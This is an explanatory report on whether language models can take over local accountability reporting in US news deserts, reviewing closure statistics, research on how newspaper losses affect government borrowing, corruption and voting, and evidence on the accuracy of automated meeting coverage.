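# Can language models take over accountability reporting where local journalism has collapsed?

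## What local accountability reporting is and how much of it is gone

Local accountability reporting is journalism that finds out what a community's officials and public bodies do, and publishes it so that voters, courts or the officials' superiors can act on it. These bodies include the town council, the school board, the county commission, the police department, and the court that hears evictions and traffic cases. In the United States, newspapers traditionally did most of this work. Thousands of them have disappeared since 2005, and many of the rest have cut their staffs. Companies now offer to fill the gap with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

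Most of what a local paper prints is not accountability reporting. Plenty of readers care more about football scores, the weather, obituaries and the date of the harvest festival, but no official has to answer for them. Whether a story counts as accountability reporting depends more on its purpose than its topic. A story about how the school district bought stadium lights without asking for bids counts, though a report on Friday's game does not.

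The best-known figures on local news count outlets rather than stories. They come from a yearly US census by the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism. According to the initiative's *Methodology*, researchers read several editions of a newspaper where they can, looking for coverage of government meetings, such as those of the school board or the county commissioners. They exclude advertising sheets and newsletters about people and events. This is a weak test of accountability reporting, because a weekly could probably pass it by reprinting two paragraphs of the council's minutes without asking the council any questions.

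### The work, from the meeting to the follow-up

This invented example shows the steps of a reporter's job in order. A rural county's commissioners vote to renew a contract with a paving company.

The reporter's first task is to attend the meeting and write down who voted for what. She also notices that the item passed without discussion and that one commissioner left the room before the vote. Her second task is to obtain what officials have not published, in this case the contract, which is missing from the papers the county posted online. She asks the clerk for it. When the clerk stalls, she files a public-records request, a legal demand that a public body hand over documents it holds, and calls a man in the roads department who has talked to her before. Her third task is to find leads in the records that come back. A lead is a specific, documented starting point for a story. Here, the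 payment ledger shows that the company's invoices rose by a third in a year when it paved fewer miles. She still has to check and report the story, since the price of asphalt may have risen.

Her fourth task is to check claims. The chairman tells her that no other company bid, so she reads the bid file and calls two competitors. Her fifth is to decide whom to name. The state's business register shows that the company's owner has the same surname as the chairman's wife. She has to confirm that he is the wife's relative before she prints a family connection, because a mistake would injure a real person and could lead to a defamation suit. Her sixth task is to inform voters. The chairman is up for re-election in November, and residents need to know what he did with the paving money, who is running against him, and how and where to vote. Last, she asks the chairman for his response, publishes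 the story where residents will come across it, and goes back in the spring to see whether the county has put the contract out to bid.

An accurate summary of the meeting would have reported that the commission renewed a paving contract. Nearly everything in the story that a voter or judge could act on came from the documents and phone calls.

### How much is gone

Medill calls a county a news desert when no professional news outlet is based there. The Local News Initiative's podcast episode *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) puts the number of news deserts at 238 in October 2026, up 26 from a year before. That makes roughly one American county in thirteen a news desert. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that the increase is the largest in at least five years and that most of the new deserts are in the Midwest. In southern Illinois,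 a 130-mile stretch across five counties has essentially no local journalism left.

An increase of 26 implies 212 news deserts in 2025. Metzger (2025) gives that number in *The State of Local News 2025*, but the web introduction to the same edition (Local News Initiative, 2025) gives 213, so Medill seems to have revised the earlier count by one county. Either way, the increase is much larger than the previous year's, which was about six.

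Between July 2025 and August 2026 the country lost 170 newspapers, nearly three a week. *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* (Fischer, 2026) compares this with 148 in the previous edition, an increase of about 15%. But the newer count may cover as much as fourteen months, and if the older one covered twelve, the monthly rate hardly changed. Midsize private chains accounted for more than 40% of the closures, small independent owners for about a third, and the ten largest chains for less than a tenth. Newspaper revenue is falling by about 5% this year, while the price of newsprint has risen by nearly 18%. *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), a Medill press release in Editor & Publisher, reports a 50% drop in traffic to local newspapers' websites. Metzger linked an earlier fall in traffic partly to search engines that answer with AI-written summaries.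 If so, the technology proposed as a replacement for local reporting has also been drawing readers away from the papers.

About 5,400 newspapers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004, and jobs have fallen much faster. According to Metzger's figures, newspaper employment fell by three-quarters, from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,550 in 2024, but those totals include printers, drivers and advertising staff. Newsroom staff fell from 75,000 in 2005 to just under 30,000 in 2023, according to Medill estimates in *Confronting the Future of Local News*. That is a drop from about eight people per paper to about five.

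A count of outlets leaves out those three people, one of whom may well have been the city hall reporter. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper in Marion, Illinois, still publishes daily online, but it has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. A former reporter there told the Local News Initiative that nobody routinely gets to the outlying counties. Larger dailies are cutting staff too, with severe layoffs in late summer 2026 at chains including McClatchy and Lee Enterprises.

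County counts also miss differences between towns. *Washington losing three more newspapers as Carpenter consolidates* (Dudley, 2026) describes how one chain is merging its weeklies in Renton, Kent, Auburn and Federal Way into a single title. These four cities near Seattle each lose their own paper, but the number of news deserts doesn't change because their county still has other outlets. *Digital startups are a bright spot* (Kennedy, 2025) raises the same problem in Massachusetts, where one small town may have a strong outlet and the town next door none. *Assessing Washington’s local news ecosystem* (Waananen Jones, 2026) addresses the problem by measuring which outlets exist separately from how much news they can produce given their budgets, staff and publication schedules.

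The county count can also overstate the loss, because a county with no outlet of its own counts as a news desert even if broadcasts from elsewhere reach it. In 2025, public radio signals, including those from repeater stations, extended into 82% of news deserts. But extending a signal into a county costs less than paying a reporter to cover it, so a county with a signal may still have no reporter. Congress also withdrew federal funding for public broadcasting that summer.

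The number of people affected depends heavily on the measure. Metzger combined the news deserts with the 1,525 counties that have a single news source, usually a weekly, and found that almost 50 million people, one American in seven, have limited or no access to local news. The 2026 surge may not have changed that total much, because a county that loses its last outlet was usually already in the single-source group. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) counts journalists instead. It reports 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 residents nationwide, down from about 40 in 2002, and more than 209 million people in places where essential local reporting has "all but disappeared."

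The larger number deserves some suspicion. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support of local journalism. Its index page describes about 70% of counties as below the national average, but its press release, *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026), calls 70% of counties "severely undercovered." If those are the same counties, "severely" is an overstatement. Still, the fall of roughly 80% in journalists per resident is probably a better guide to what has happened to coverage of council meetings than the 40% fall in newspapers.

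Studies in other countries have found similar losses, but they define them differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Medill's. In its 2019 Digital Platforms Inquiry, Australia's competition regulator counted 106 local and regional newspapers that had closed over the preceding decade and found 21 local government areas that had lost their local coverage. The Local News Research Project at Toronto Metropolitan University has recorded more than 500 closures of local outlets in Canada since 2008. Britain's 2019 Cairncross Review estimated that the number of frontline press journalists, including those at national papers, fell from 23,000 to 17,000 in ten years.

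The Local News Initiative identified 287 American news startups between 2022 and 2026, but they tend to open where they can find customers. More than 90% of digital-only local sites in the 2025 census were in metropolitan counties. News deserts are mostly rural, and their median household income is about $61,600, compared with $77,700 nationally. Such places struggle to pay for even one reporter, so a publication that costs almost nothing to produce sounds attractive there.

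### What the models are, and three ways to use them

A language model is a program that writes text in response to instructions. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of a word across an enormous quantity of text, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Asked to summarize council minutes, it produces the summary piece by piece, each a plausible continuation of everything before it. This process can produce a hallucination, a statement that the model's sources do not support but that is written as fact and reads exactly like the correct sentences around it. For example, if the minutes record a 4–1 vote without naming the dissenter, the summary might name one.

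A common remedy for hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation. A developer splits a collection of documents, such as ten years of minutes, into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, a search step finds the passages that match it best and passes them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer from them. An editor can then check the answer against the passages. This method lowers the risk of hallucination but doesn't remove it. The search may miss the decisive page, the model may misstate the contents of the page it receives, and the collection won't include a contract that the county never released.

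An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search, files or email. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command, until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. In the paving case, an agent could download every agenda, compare five years of payment ledgers and email the clerk about the missing contract. It could not detect that a commissioner had left the room unless a camera was running.

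A system can credibly take over a task only if it does the task well enough that a voter, a judge or a superior can act on the result without redoing the work. This standard matters even in a county with no reporter, because a false accusation against a named school principal leaves the county worse off than no coverage would. For simpler work, such as listing next week's agenda items, any coverage is mostly better than none. What the standard requires of a model also depends on how much human work surrounds it.

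In the unsupervised arrangement, nobody reads the model's text before publication. The model would have to perform every task the outlet promises, and its error rate on statements about real people would have to be tolerable without human review. Officials would have to answer its questions, and some person or company would have to take responsibility for what it publishes and correct errors. A large number of sites or articles would be little evidence that an outlet was doing original reporting. Patch, a network of local websites, ran more than 11,000 sites in 2025, but Medill found original local reporting on only 535; almost all the others carried aggregated news briefs. The Local News Initiative also excludes "AI-generated content farms" from its count of digital networks, so an automated site of that kind would not change its county's classification as a news desert.

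In the single-editor arrangement, one person oversees a largely automated outlet, and the main constraint is that person's time. An editor who handles thirty items a day has sixteen minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, with no time left for phone calls. The editor must be able to find the model's mistakes in those minutes, so in practice each claim has to be directly traceable to a document or a point in a recording. The editor must also do whatever the model cannot, such as winning the trust of a source in the roads department.

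In the newsroom-tool arrangement, reporters use the model for parts of tasks but still do the reporting themselves. This helps only if the model saves more time than reporters spend checking its output, and if the publisher uses the saved hours to cover more public bodies instead of cutting another job. A paper like the Southern Illinoisan, which has three reporters, might gain a good deal. The 238 news deserts have no local newsroom to use the tool, so someone would first have to hire a reporter there, or a paper in the next county would have to send one.

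## What local reporting did for government accountability

Researchers have estimated how local reporting affects government by studying what changes after a newspaper closes. They have mostly found that after a daily paper closes, local governments pay more to borrow and federal prosecutors file more corruption cases. These effects are modest, and most of the evidence comes from daily papers, not from the small weeklies that are usually the last outlet in a rural county.

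Reporting can affect a government in three ways. Voters may learn something and vote differently. Others may act on what they learn, as when a prosecutor opens a case or a lender asks for a higher interest rate. Officials may also behave better because they expect somebody to find out if they don't, even if the paper publishes nothing. In the paving example, the commissioners might have put the contract out to bid because a reporter had asked about the last one.

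A replacement for the paper could inform voters about a contract by giving them an accurate account before the election. Deterring the commissioners would take more, because they would have to believe that someone will read the ledger and question them about it.

### Comparing places before and after a closure

A county whose newspaper closes may pay less to borrow five years later because interest rates have fallen everywhere. To account for this, researchers use a difference-in-differences design. They take the change in places that lost a paper, subtract the change over the same years in similar places that kept theirs, and attribute the remainder to the closure.

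Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness*, applied it to municipal bonds, through which counties, cities and school districts borrow from investors. In counties that lost a daily newspaper, the average interest rate on new bonds fell from 4.047% to 3.556%. Someone who looked only at those counties would conclude that losing a paper had cut borrowing costs by almost half a percentage point. But in matched counties in the same states, the rate fell from 4.062% to 3.526%, which is a slightly larger drop. The difference between the two drops is 0.045 of a percentage point, or 4.5 basis points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

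This comparison assumes that the two groups of counties would have followed the same trend if no paper had closed. But papers tend to close where shops are boarded up and young people are leaving. Lenders would charge such a county more anyway, and it might have more corruption for reasons unrelated to the press. Researchers can check whether the two groups were already diverging before the closures. A better test is to find a paper that closed for reasons that had little to do with the local economy.

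The Cincinnati Post closed at the end of 2007, when a thirty-year agreement to share operations with its rival, the Cincinnati Enquirer, ran out. The Post's circulation had been falling, but the two papers had signed the agreement in 1977, so the date of the closure can't have been a response to conditions in Cincinnati's suburbs thirty years later.

### What lenders charged

For their main estimate, Gao and colleagues compared bonds in 204 counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015 with bonds in 1,062 counties that didn't. They controlled for features that affect a bond's price, such as its maturity and credit rating, and for each county's population, income and job growth. Municipal bonds rarely trade and their prices react slowly, so they started the "after" period three years after a closure. From then on, a county paid about 5.5 basis points more to borrow than it would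 have without the closure.

Revenue bonds account for most of this. They typically pay for a single project, such as a hospital, and are backed only by that project's income, so lenders can lose money if it is badly managed. Their rates rose by 10.6 basis points. Rates on general-obligation bonds, which a government repays out of taxes, rose by about 2 basis points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Closures had no significant effect on insured bonds before 2008, when insurers' guarantees were reliable, but raised their rates by 6.6 basis points after the financial crisis left most of the big insurers insolvent or downgraded. Lenders seem to have been charging for a greater risk that officials would mismanage the money.

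The average bond issue in the study was about $65 million, with a duration of about ten years, so each basis point adds $6,500 a year. The paper's abstract gives a figure of $650,000 over ten years, which assumes an increase of ten basis points, roughly the effect on revenue bonds alone. At the average increase of 5.5 basis points, the same issue costs $35,750 more a year, or about $360,000 over the decade. A rural county that borrowed $5 million at the same markup would pay an extra $27,500 over ten years, which is less than it would cost to employ a reporter for one year.

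*Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, from the campaign group Rebuild Local News, scales up Gao and colleagues' result to reach the national total in its title. The accuracy of that total depends on how closely the loss of a daily newspaper in 204 counties resembles a shortage of reporters elsewhere. Gao and colleagues excluded the 1,863 counties that had no daily at any point during the study period. Most of those counties are small and thinly populated, as are many of today's news deserts.

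Local economic decline doesn't seem to explain the main result. Population and employment grew slightly faster in the counties that lost papers than in the others. Gao and colleagues also matched each closure county with a neighbour of similar size that had its own newspaper. A regional slump would have affected both counties, but rates rose significantly only where the paper had closed, and the gap between neighbours was 7.3 basis points. Losing one paper made no significant difference in counties with four or more, where readers still had plenty of local coverage.

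Their test using Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, is less convincing. Craigslist took advertising away from newspapers as it spread from city to city, and its arrival had no obvious direct link to the finances of nearby counties. It raised a county's chance of losing its paper by about ten percentage points and the county's borrowing costs by four to six basis points. Gao and colleagues attribute this increase in borrowing costs to the closures that Craigslist caused. But if only one county in ten lost its paper this way, and closures were the only way Craigslist could affect interest rates, each closure must have added 40 to 60 basis points, at least seven times the main estimate. More likely, Craigslist also weakened the papers that survived by cutting the income that paid their reporters. If so, the test is decent evidence that smaller newsrooms cost taxpayers money, but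 it can't confirm how much a closure costs.

Local governments also showed signs of the mismanagement that lenders apparently feared. After a closure, a government was about three percentage points more likely to sell its bonds by negotiating with an underwriter, which usually costs more than inviting competing bids. In counties that had lost a paper, the county government's share of all local wages was 1.3 percentage points higher than in counties that hadn't, a difference of about $1.4 million in the median county, and taxes were about $85 per resident higher. The wage and tax figures deserve less weight than the borrowing costs because they don't account for differences between the counties that existed before the closures.

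The internet did not clearly make up for lost newspapers, since the effect of a closure was not significantly smaller in states where more people used it. Starting a new paper evidently doesn't immediately undo the effect of a closure either. In 42 counties that gained a newspaper, borrowing costs fell by only one basis point, which could easily be chance. The new papers were fairly small, whereas the papers that closed had often been in town for decades.

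### Officials who expect someone to look

Bell, a suburb of Los Angeles, had about 37,000 residents and a median household income of about $30,000. It paid its city manager, Robert Rizzo, $787,637 a year. He had started on $72,000 in 1993 and received large, regular raises. The police chief earned $457,000, about 50% more than the police chief of Los Angeles. As Gao and colleagues recount, Bell's local newspaper had shut in the late 1990s, Los Angeles television stations rarely covered the city, and residents tried and failed to get the media's attention. In July 2010, Los Angeles Times reporters investigated the salaries of Bell's employees. Two months later, the county's district attorney charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million in public money.

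The case doesn't prove that the lack of a newspaper caused the overpayment. Rizzo was already the manager while the local paper was still publishing, and one city can't show how often towns without news coverage overpay their officials. The case shows more clearly what reporting can do once it starts. Residents had wondered for years how their officials could afford to live so well, but prosecutors could do much more with a list of salaries than with a suspicion.

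In 2009 David Simon, who created the television series *The Wire*, told a Senate hearing that the decline of newspapers would make this "one of the great times to be a corrupt politician." Matherly and Greenwood tested the idea in *No News is Bad News* (2023), using the closures of 65 major dailies. They counted federal corruption charges in each US court district from 1996 to 2018, 91,888 cases in total, and compared districts before and after a closure with districts that had none. After a closure, the number of defendants rose by 6.0%, charges by 6.8% and cases by 7.3%, or about three more cases a year in an average district.

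If federal prosecutors had relied on newspapers to find crimes, charges should have fallen when the papers closed, but they rose. Former and current prosecutors told Matherly and Greenwood that most of their cases come from the FBI and other agencies within the Justice Department. So the closures probably did not stop prosecutors from finding crimes, and the more likely explanation is that more people were breaking the law. Matherly and Greenwood suggest that corrupt officials overestimate how much newspapers uncover and relax when one closes. If so, a paper deters some corruption that it would not have uncovered.

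They acknowledge that they couldn't confirm this. They found no support for the idea that closures let worse candidates into office, or that the loss of auditing by reporters explained the rise. Greenwood, writing in Columbia Journalism Review, also reported no link with public-records requests. Deterrence remains a possible explanation mainly because the others lacked support, which is not evidence for deterrence itself.

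The timing only partly fits the idea that newspaper closures lead people to commit crimes. In the 1,383 cases where Matherly and Greenwood could date the start of the crime from charging documents, charges came about nine years later on average. Yet charges were already significantly higher two years after a closure, so that early rise can't come mainly from people who turned to crime because the paper had gone. It might reflect people who were already stealing and became careless, or something else wrong in those districts. The later figures fit better, because the increase in charges keeps growing and is about 14% in the eighth year.

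Some alternative explanations look unlikely. Districts that lost a paper had shown no unusual rise in corruption charges beforehand, and drug charges didn't change after a closure, so prosecutors weren't simply becoming more aggressive about everything. A similar comparison in Brazil, where 65 dailies closed, also found more corruption cases, though that estimate is barely statistically significant. The scale of the effect is less certain.

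Federal court districts are large, and some cover a whole state, so the loss of one paper while others kept publishing seems unlikely to explain all of a 7% rise across a district. Some of the rise may reflect a general decline in the regional press, although the result held when Matherly and Greenwood controlled for the number of journalists.

They also tested whether openings of newer outlets made up for the loss, and found no significant offset from non-profit newsrooms, high-quality local news sites, partisan sites made to look like local papers, or Patch sites. The estimated effect of a non-profit opening is a fall in charges of about 5%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 13%, which would more than cancel the effect of a closure, to a rise of about 3%. The data therefore can't distinguish a useless non-profit newsroom from a very useful one. Partisan sites of the kind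 they counted often carried stories generated by algorithms, so the study does cover an early form of automated outlet. But its data end in 2018, before language models were writing local news, so it can't show whether outlets built on those models deter wrongdoing.

Companies also seem to respond when a local newspaper closes. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines violations of federal rules, mostly on workplace safety, at the factories, shops and other facilities of publicly traded companies. It covers 33 closures of daily papers, which affected 1,357 facilities in 49 counties. In the three years after a closure, violations at those facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with facilities elsewhere.

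Those percentages are rough. At least five-sixths of the yearly records for individual facilities show no violation, and zero has no logarithm, so Heese and colleagues added one to every count and every penalty before taking logarithms. The 15.2% is therefore not simply the rise in the average fine. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and in facilities of larger companies and those that local papers wrote about more often. That pattern is hard to attribute to a slump in the local economy, which would presumably have affected well-known and obscure companies alike.

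### What voters learned, and what they did with it

Newspaper markets and congressional districts rarely cover the same area, and *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) used this mismatch to study voters. In northwestern Missouri, 93% of the St. Joseph News-Press's readers lived in one congressional district, so the paper had good reason to cover that district's representative. The Kansas City Star sold in the southern part of the district, but only 18% of its readers lived in the district. Voters in the same district could therefore see very different amounts of news about their representative, for reasons that had little to do with their interest in politics.

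Snyder and Strömberg measured how well newspaper markets fit districts with an index called congruence. For each paper sold in an area, they multiplied its share of local newspaper sales by the share of its readers who live in the district, and added up the results. Suppose one paper has 60% of local sales, and 90% of its readers live in the district. Another has the other 40% of sales, and 10% of its readers live there. Congruence is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. The average district scores 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

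Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top added about 50 articles a year about the representative in a typical paper and raised the chance that a voter could name a House candidate by about 28 percentage points. Only 31% of all voters could name one. Representatives from the best-covered districts testified at about 1.5 more hearings per two-year Congress, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records was about a quarter smaller there. Their areas also received about 10% more federal spending per resident. This last result is the least certain, because it shrank to 3–5% when the comparison relied only on changes to district boundaries.

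A typical difference between districts is about a quarter of the scale, which would mean roughly seven percentage points more voters who can name a candidate. Congruence made no difference to whether people could name a senator or knew which party controlled the House, so the effect isn't just due to people in some districts following politics more closely.

*Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) applies the same approach to state legislatures, which are closer to local government than Congress is, using data from 2000 to 2022. Only one voter in ten could name their state legislator. A one-standard-deviation increase in congruence raised that share by 2.9 percentage points and reduced the share of presidential voters who left the legislative race blank by 0.6 points, from an average of about 4%. Legislators who received better coverage missed fewer votes and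 sponsored about two more bills, and candidates benefited more from being moderate where coverage was better.

However, the same increase in coverage raised the electoral advantage of sitting legislators from about four percentage points to five. Reporting on a legislator's work also gives that legislator free publicity, and challengers get less of it, so better-informed voters are not necessarily more likely to vote an incumbent out.

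The evidence on town and city elections is thinner. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido studied the closure of the Cincinnati Post, which had only about 25,000 subscribers. In the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on it most, fewer candidates ran for municipal office the next year, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout and campaign spending fell. The closure's fixed date makes this a good test of cause and effect, but the study covers one paper in one metropolitan area, and its estimates are imprecise.

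Meghan Rubado and Jay Jennings studied staff cuts rather than closures. They followed 11 California newspapers and the cities those papers covered, and found that mayoral races were less competitive where newsrooms had shrunk sharply. They also found weaker signs of lower turnout. Governing's *When no news isn’t good news* (2019) also reported that recent academic studies had linked closures and declining coverage to fewer candidates. Eleven papers is a small sample, but the finding matters because so many surviving papers have lost reporters.

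Over a longer period, the effects on elections look smaller. Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson examined openings and closures of US daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004, concentrating on the years before 1928. One additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and the first paper in a market accounted for most of the effect. They found no clear evidence that newspapers systematically helped or hurt incumbents. The effect on incumbents remains unsettled, because Myers's results suggest that coverage helps them in state legislatures, while the Cincinnati results suggest that losing coverage helped them in the Kentucky suburbs.

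### Weak papers, captured papers and the price of an investigation

An average effect obscures differences between papers, some of which scrutinized government very little. Gao and colleagues searched the archives of dailies that later closed and found about 150 articles a year that mentioned local government together with its budget, compared with about 750 that mentioned football. Government coverage fell to about 80 articles in the year of the closure, so scrutiny of a county's government had often declined before its paper closed.

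Some papers had reason to avoid criticising local companies. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales describe how local media played down pollution by the chemical company DuPont, by far the largest employer in the area. Umit Gurun and Alexander Butler found that papers in Pittsburgh and St. Louis, after losing other advertising to Craigslist, wrote more favourably about local companies that advertised with them. So a paper in financial trouble may become a worse watchdog well before it closes.

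Gao and colleagues argue that governments are less able than companies to buy favourable coverage, because they are not usually an important source of a paper's revenue. That is plausible for a daily in a large county, but less so for a small weekly, which may depend on the legal notices that local governments pay it to print. Such a paper might hesitate to ask about a county paving contract for fear of losing that income.

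Good investigations can be worth far more than they cost. One case in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), by James Hamilton of Stanford University, is a Raleigh News & Observer series about failures in North Carolina's probation system. The series cost the paper roughly $217,000. Hamilton estimated that the resulting reforms produced benefits of about $62 million in their first full year, or about $287 for every dollar the paper spent. He attributed most of the benefits to a drop in murders committed by people on probation.

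The estimate depends heavily on the monetary value he assigned to a life and on the assumption that the reforms caused the fall in murders. He also picked investigations that had led to policy changes, so the ratio is for a successful story, not an average one. Newsrooms also have to pay for the many leads that come to nothing. Even so, the example shows why the market supplies too little of this work, since people across North Carolina benefited whether or not they had ever bought the paper.

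None of these researchers measured which part of a reporter's job produced an effect, so the last column below is an inference from the kind of story each effect seems to require.

| Measured effect | Size | Likely route | Reporting task that plausibly produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher borrowing costs after a daily closes (Gao and colleagues) | 5.5 basis points on all bonds, 10.6 on revenue bonds | Lenders know less, and officials manage money less carefully | Obtaining unpublished contracts and audits; finding leads in financial records |
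| More federal corruption cases after a major daily closes (Matherly and Greenwood) | 7.3% | Officials expect less scrutiny | Finding leads, naming those responsible and following up |
| Higher penalties for companies after a daily closes (Heese and colleagues) | 15.2% | Companies expect less bad publicity | Checking claims and naming the company |
| More voters able to name a House candidate (Snyder and Strömberg) | About 28 percentage points across the full range of congruence | Voters learn who represents them | Informing voters |
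| More appearances at congressional hearings (Snyder and Strömberg) | About 1.5 per Congress across the same range | Representatives expect credit or blame | Attending proceedings and reporting who did what |
| Fewer voters skipping the state legislative race (Myers) | 0.6 percentage points per standard deviation of congruence | Voters learn about the candidates | Informing voters |
| Fewer missed votes by state legislators (Myers) | 0.3 percentage points per standard deviation of congruence | Legislators expect someone to notice | Attending meetings and recording votes |
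| Fewer municipal candidates after the Cincinnati Post closed (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido) | Imprecise | Challengers find it harder to reach voters | Informing voters; covering meetings |
| Less competition for mayor after newsroom cuts (Rubado and Jennings) | Significant, but from only 11 newspapers | Challengers find it harder to reach voters | Informing voters; covering meetings |

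## Covering public meetings

A language model covers a public meeting from its recording. Software downloads the video, transcribes it, and matches the transcript to the agenda and its attached documents. A model then summarizes each item, and a person or the model decides which items matter. Models already count votes accurately and write good short summaries, but they often attribute remarks to the wrong speaker and tend to skip routine items in which officials approve contracts without discussion. Most of the stories that newsrooms credit to these tools began when a model flagged part of a meeting, and a reporter did the rest of the work.

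### Recordings and transcripts

The procedure fails if nobody has posted a recording. *PUBLICSPEAK* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 2,800 local governments had put meeting videos on YouTube by 2022. The United States has about 90,000 local government bodies, including school boards and special districts, according to Ulrike Langer's newsletter on media innovation. Many governments post their videos elsewhere. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) uses recordings of more than 25,000 council meetings from 115 California cities, only 52 of which used YouTube. A tool that checks only YouTube, as several do, would have missed more than half of those cities. Every city in the study had at least 30,000 residents, so it doesn't show how often rural county boards post videos.

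Some recordings are unusable. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) downloaded 1,618 recordings from seven cities for *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* but couldn't use 51 of them, including all nine from Oakland, because the files were corrupted or too short or the software couldn't separate the voices. Losing 3% of recordings hardly affects a study of averages, but a town's residents may miss news of an important decision, such as a council vote to close the library.

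An automated site may also publish an article about a recording that contains no meeting. Citizen Portal turns recordings of public bodies into short articles, and its data also feed the automated local papers that Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News* (2026) describes. In October 2025 it published an article about a Minnesota school district under the headline *No civic meeting items found* (2025). The recording contained a promotion for an after-school programme. The article did no harm, but an editor who glanced at it would presumably not have published it.

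The speech-recognition software that turns meeting audio into text handles ordinary English fairly well and does worst on names. YouTube's captions for a council meeting in Alabama, reproduced in Red Tape Recordings' *City of Hartselle* (2025), turn the opening prayer into an "invitation" by "Mike Swford." According to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), the publisher of Tucson Daily Brief, an Arizona site that drafts meeting reports with a model, said in an interview that his software can mangle Spanish-language names. Misspelt names are also the most common error at Locunity, a California company that sells reports on public meetings. Locunity prevents many mistakes by giving its system a list of expected speakers beforehand. Such a list helps more with council members and staff than with residents who speak unannounced.

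### Who said it

A transcript of the words alone doesn't show who said them. A separate program groups stretches of audio by voice, a step called diarization, and gives each voice a label such as "speaker 6." A language model then looks for clues to each speaker's name, such as a clerk calling the next person to speak. The diarization program may give two people the same label, and the model may match a voice to the wrong name.

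Liu and colleagues' software separated speakers with 89% accuracy, and most of its mistakes came from people talking over one another. A model then used the audio to classify each speaker as an official or a member of the public. It was right 87.7% of the time, about as often as the human annotators agreed with each other.

Identifying speakers is harder. Martin and Venugopal had research assistants name 1,300 speakers from transcripts and compared their answers with a model's. The assistants and the model both gave a name for 960 speakers, and the last names matched exactly for 74% of them. Some mismatches were trivial, such as variant spellings, but for 125 speakers (13%) the names were completely different. In 86% of those cases, the model's name appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so the model had usually attributed someone's words to another real person.

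For a newspaper, crediting a real councillor with a colleague's remarks is probably worse than inventing a name, because readers might notice a councillor who doesn't exist, but the misattributed quote looks normal. Locunity has a similar error rate, misattributing about one quote in ten according to Langer, though she doesn't describe how the company measured it.

The 74% figure also doesn't measure how accurately the system spells names. The research assistants worked from the same transcripts as the model, so if the speech-recognition software had turned "Nguyen" into "Winn," both would have written "Winn," and the comparison would have counted it as a match.

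People who watch remotely struggle with names too, whereas someone in the room can ask for them after the meeting. City Bureau, a Chicago nonprofit, runs a network called Documenters that pays residents to attend and take notes on public meetings. In City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026), one Documenter complains that board members often don't give their names or have name cards, so a remote viewer has to search the city's website for their faces.

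Longer meetings produce more of these errors. A New York City Council hearing in October 2026 lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, who took 830 turns. If a model misnamed 13% of the speakers, about 14 people would have their words attributed to someone else. BetaNYC, the civic group that published the transcript, tells users in *NYC Council hearing transcripts* to check the video before they quote anyone.

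### Matching the talk to the agenda

The software next has to match each part of the discussion to an item. This is easiest when speakers refer to items by number. CT Mirror, a nonprofit newsroom in Connecticut, has a tool, Legitalk, that indexes the state legislature's hearings by bill. Langer (2026) reports that early versions missed many references because legislators might call the same bill "fourteen twenty-two," "one four two two" or "S.B. 1422." Angela Eichhorst, who built the tool, fixed this by giving the model examples of each form. One reporter then got through an eight-hour hearing in two hours by reading the transcript. Town council meetings may be harder to index because they mix zoning, budgets and routine approvals and often have no bill numbers to search for.

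Automated summaries of public meetings can misreport official decisions. Civic Sunlight, a start-up in Maine, emails residents automated newsletters about their town's meetings. In November 2024 its newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, reported that the council had approved money for a sports field and a library activity centre. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025), the council had only discussed the field, and the activity centre had received its funding years earlier. The system relied on what was said at the meeting and did not use the agenda or minutes, which might have revealed both errors.

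Software can also mix up meetings. The Beam, an Arizona outlet, built a chatbot for each of eight school districts so that parents could ask about the transcripts of board meetings. A student intern asked every chatbot the same four questions and checked the answers. OpenAI, whose models run the chatbots, reports that she found no invented quotes, but that the chatbots sometimes answered questions about the "most recent" meeting with material from other meetings. Such an answer might mislead a parent about what the board had just done, even if every word came from a transcript.

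### Votes

Models do well at recording votes. Martin and Venugopal had a research assistant read about 360 pages of transcripts from seven meetings and list every issue and vote. They compared the list with the output of Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. When the assistant and the model identified the same issue, they agreed 97% of the time on whether a vote took place, and they recorded the same tally for 48 of 50 votes. The official minutes confirmed the model's tally for one of the other two.

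In the last case, the assistant recorded four votes in favour and the model recorded four against. Martin and Venugopal treat this as confusion about the column order, which is reasonable for their purposes, but in a news report the same error would turn an approval into a rejection.

However, most council votes are easy to record. In the full California dataset, 87% were unanimous and about 1% failed, so a program that wrote "passed unanimously" every time would usually be right. The comparison also covered only vote totals, not how each member voted. A voter who wants to hold a councillor to account needs to know who cast the lone vote against, and if the clerk doesn't call the roll, this may be visible only on the video.

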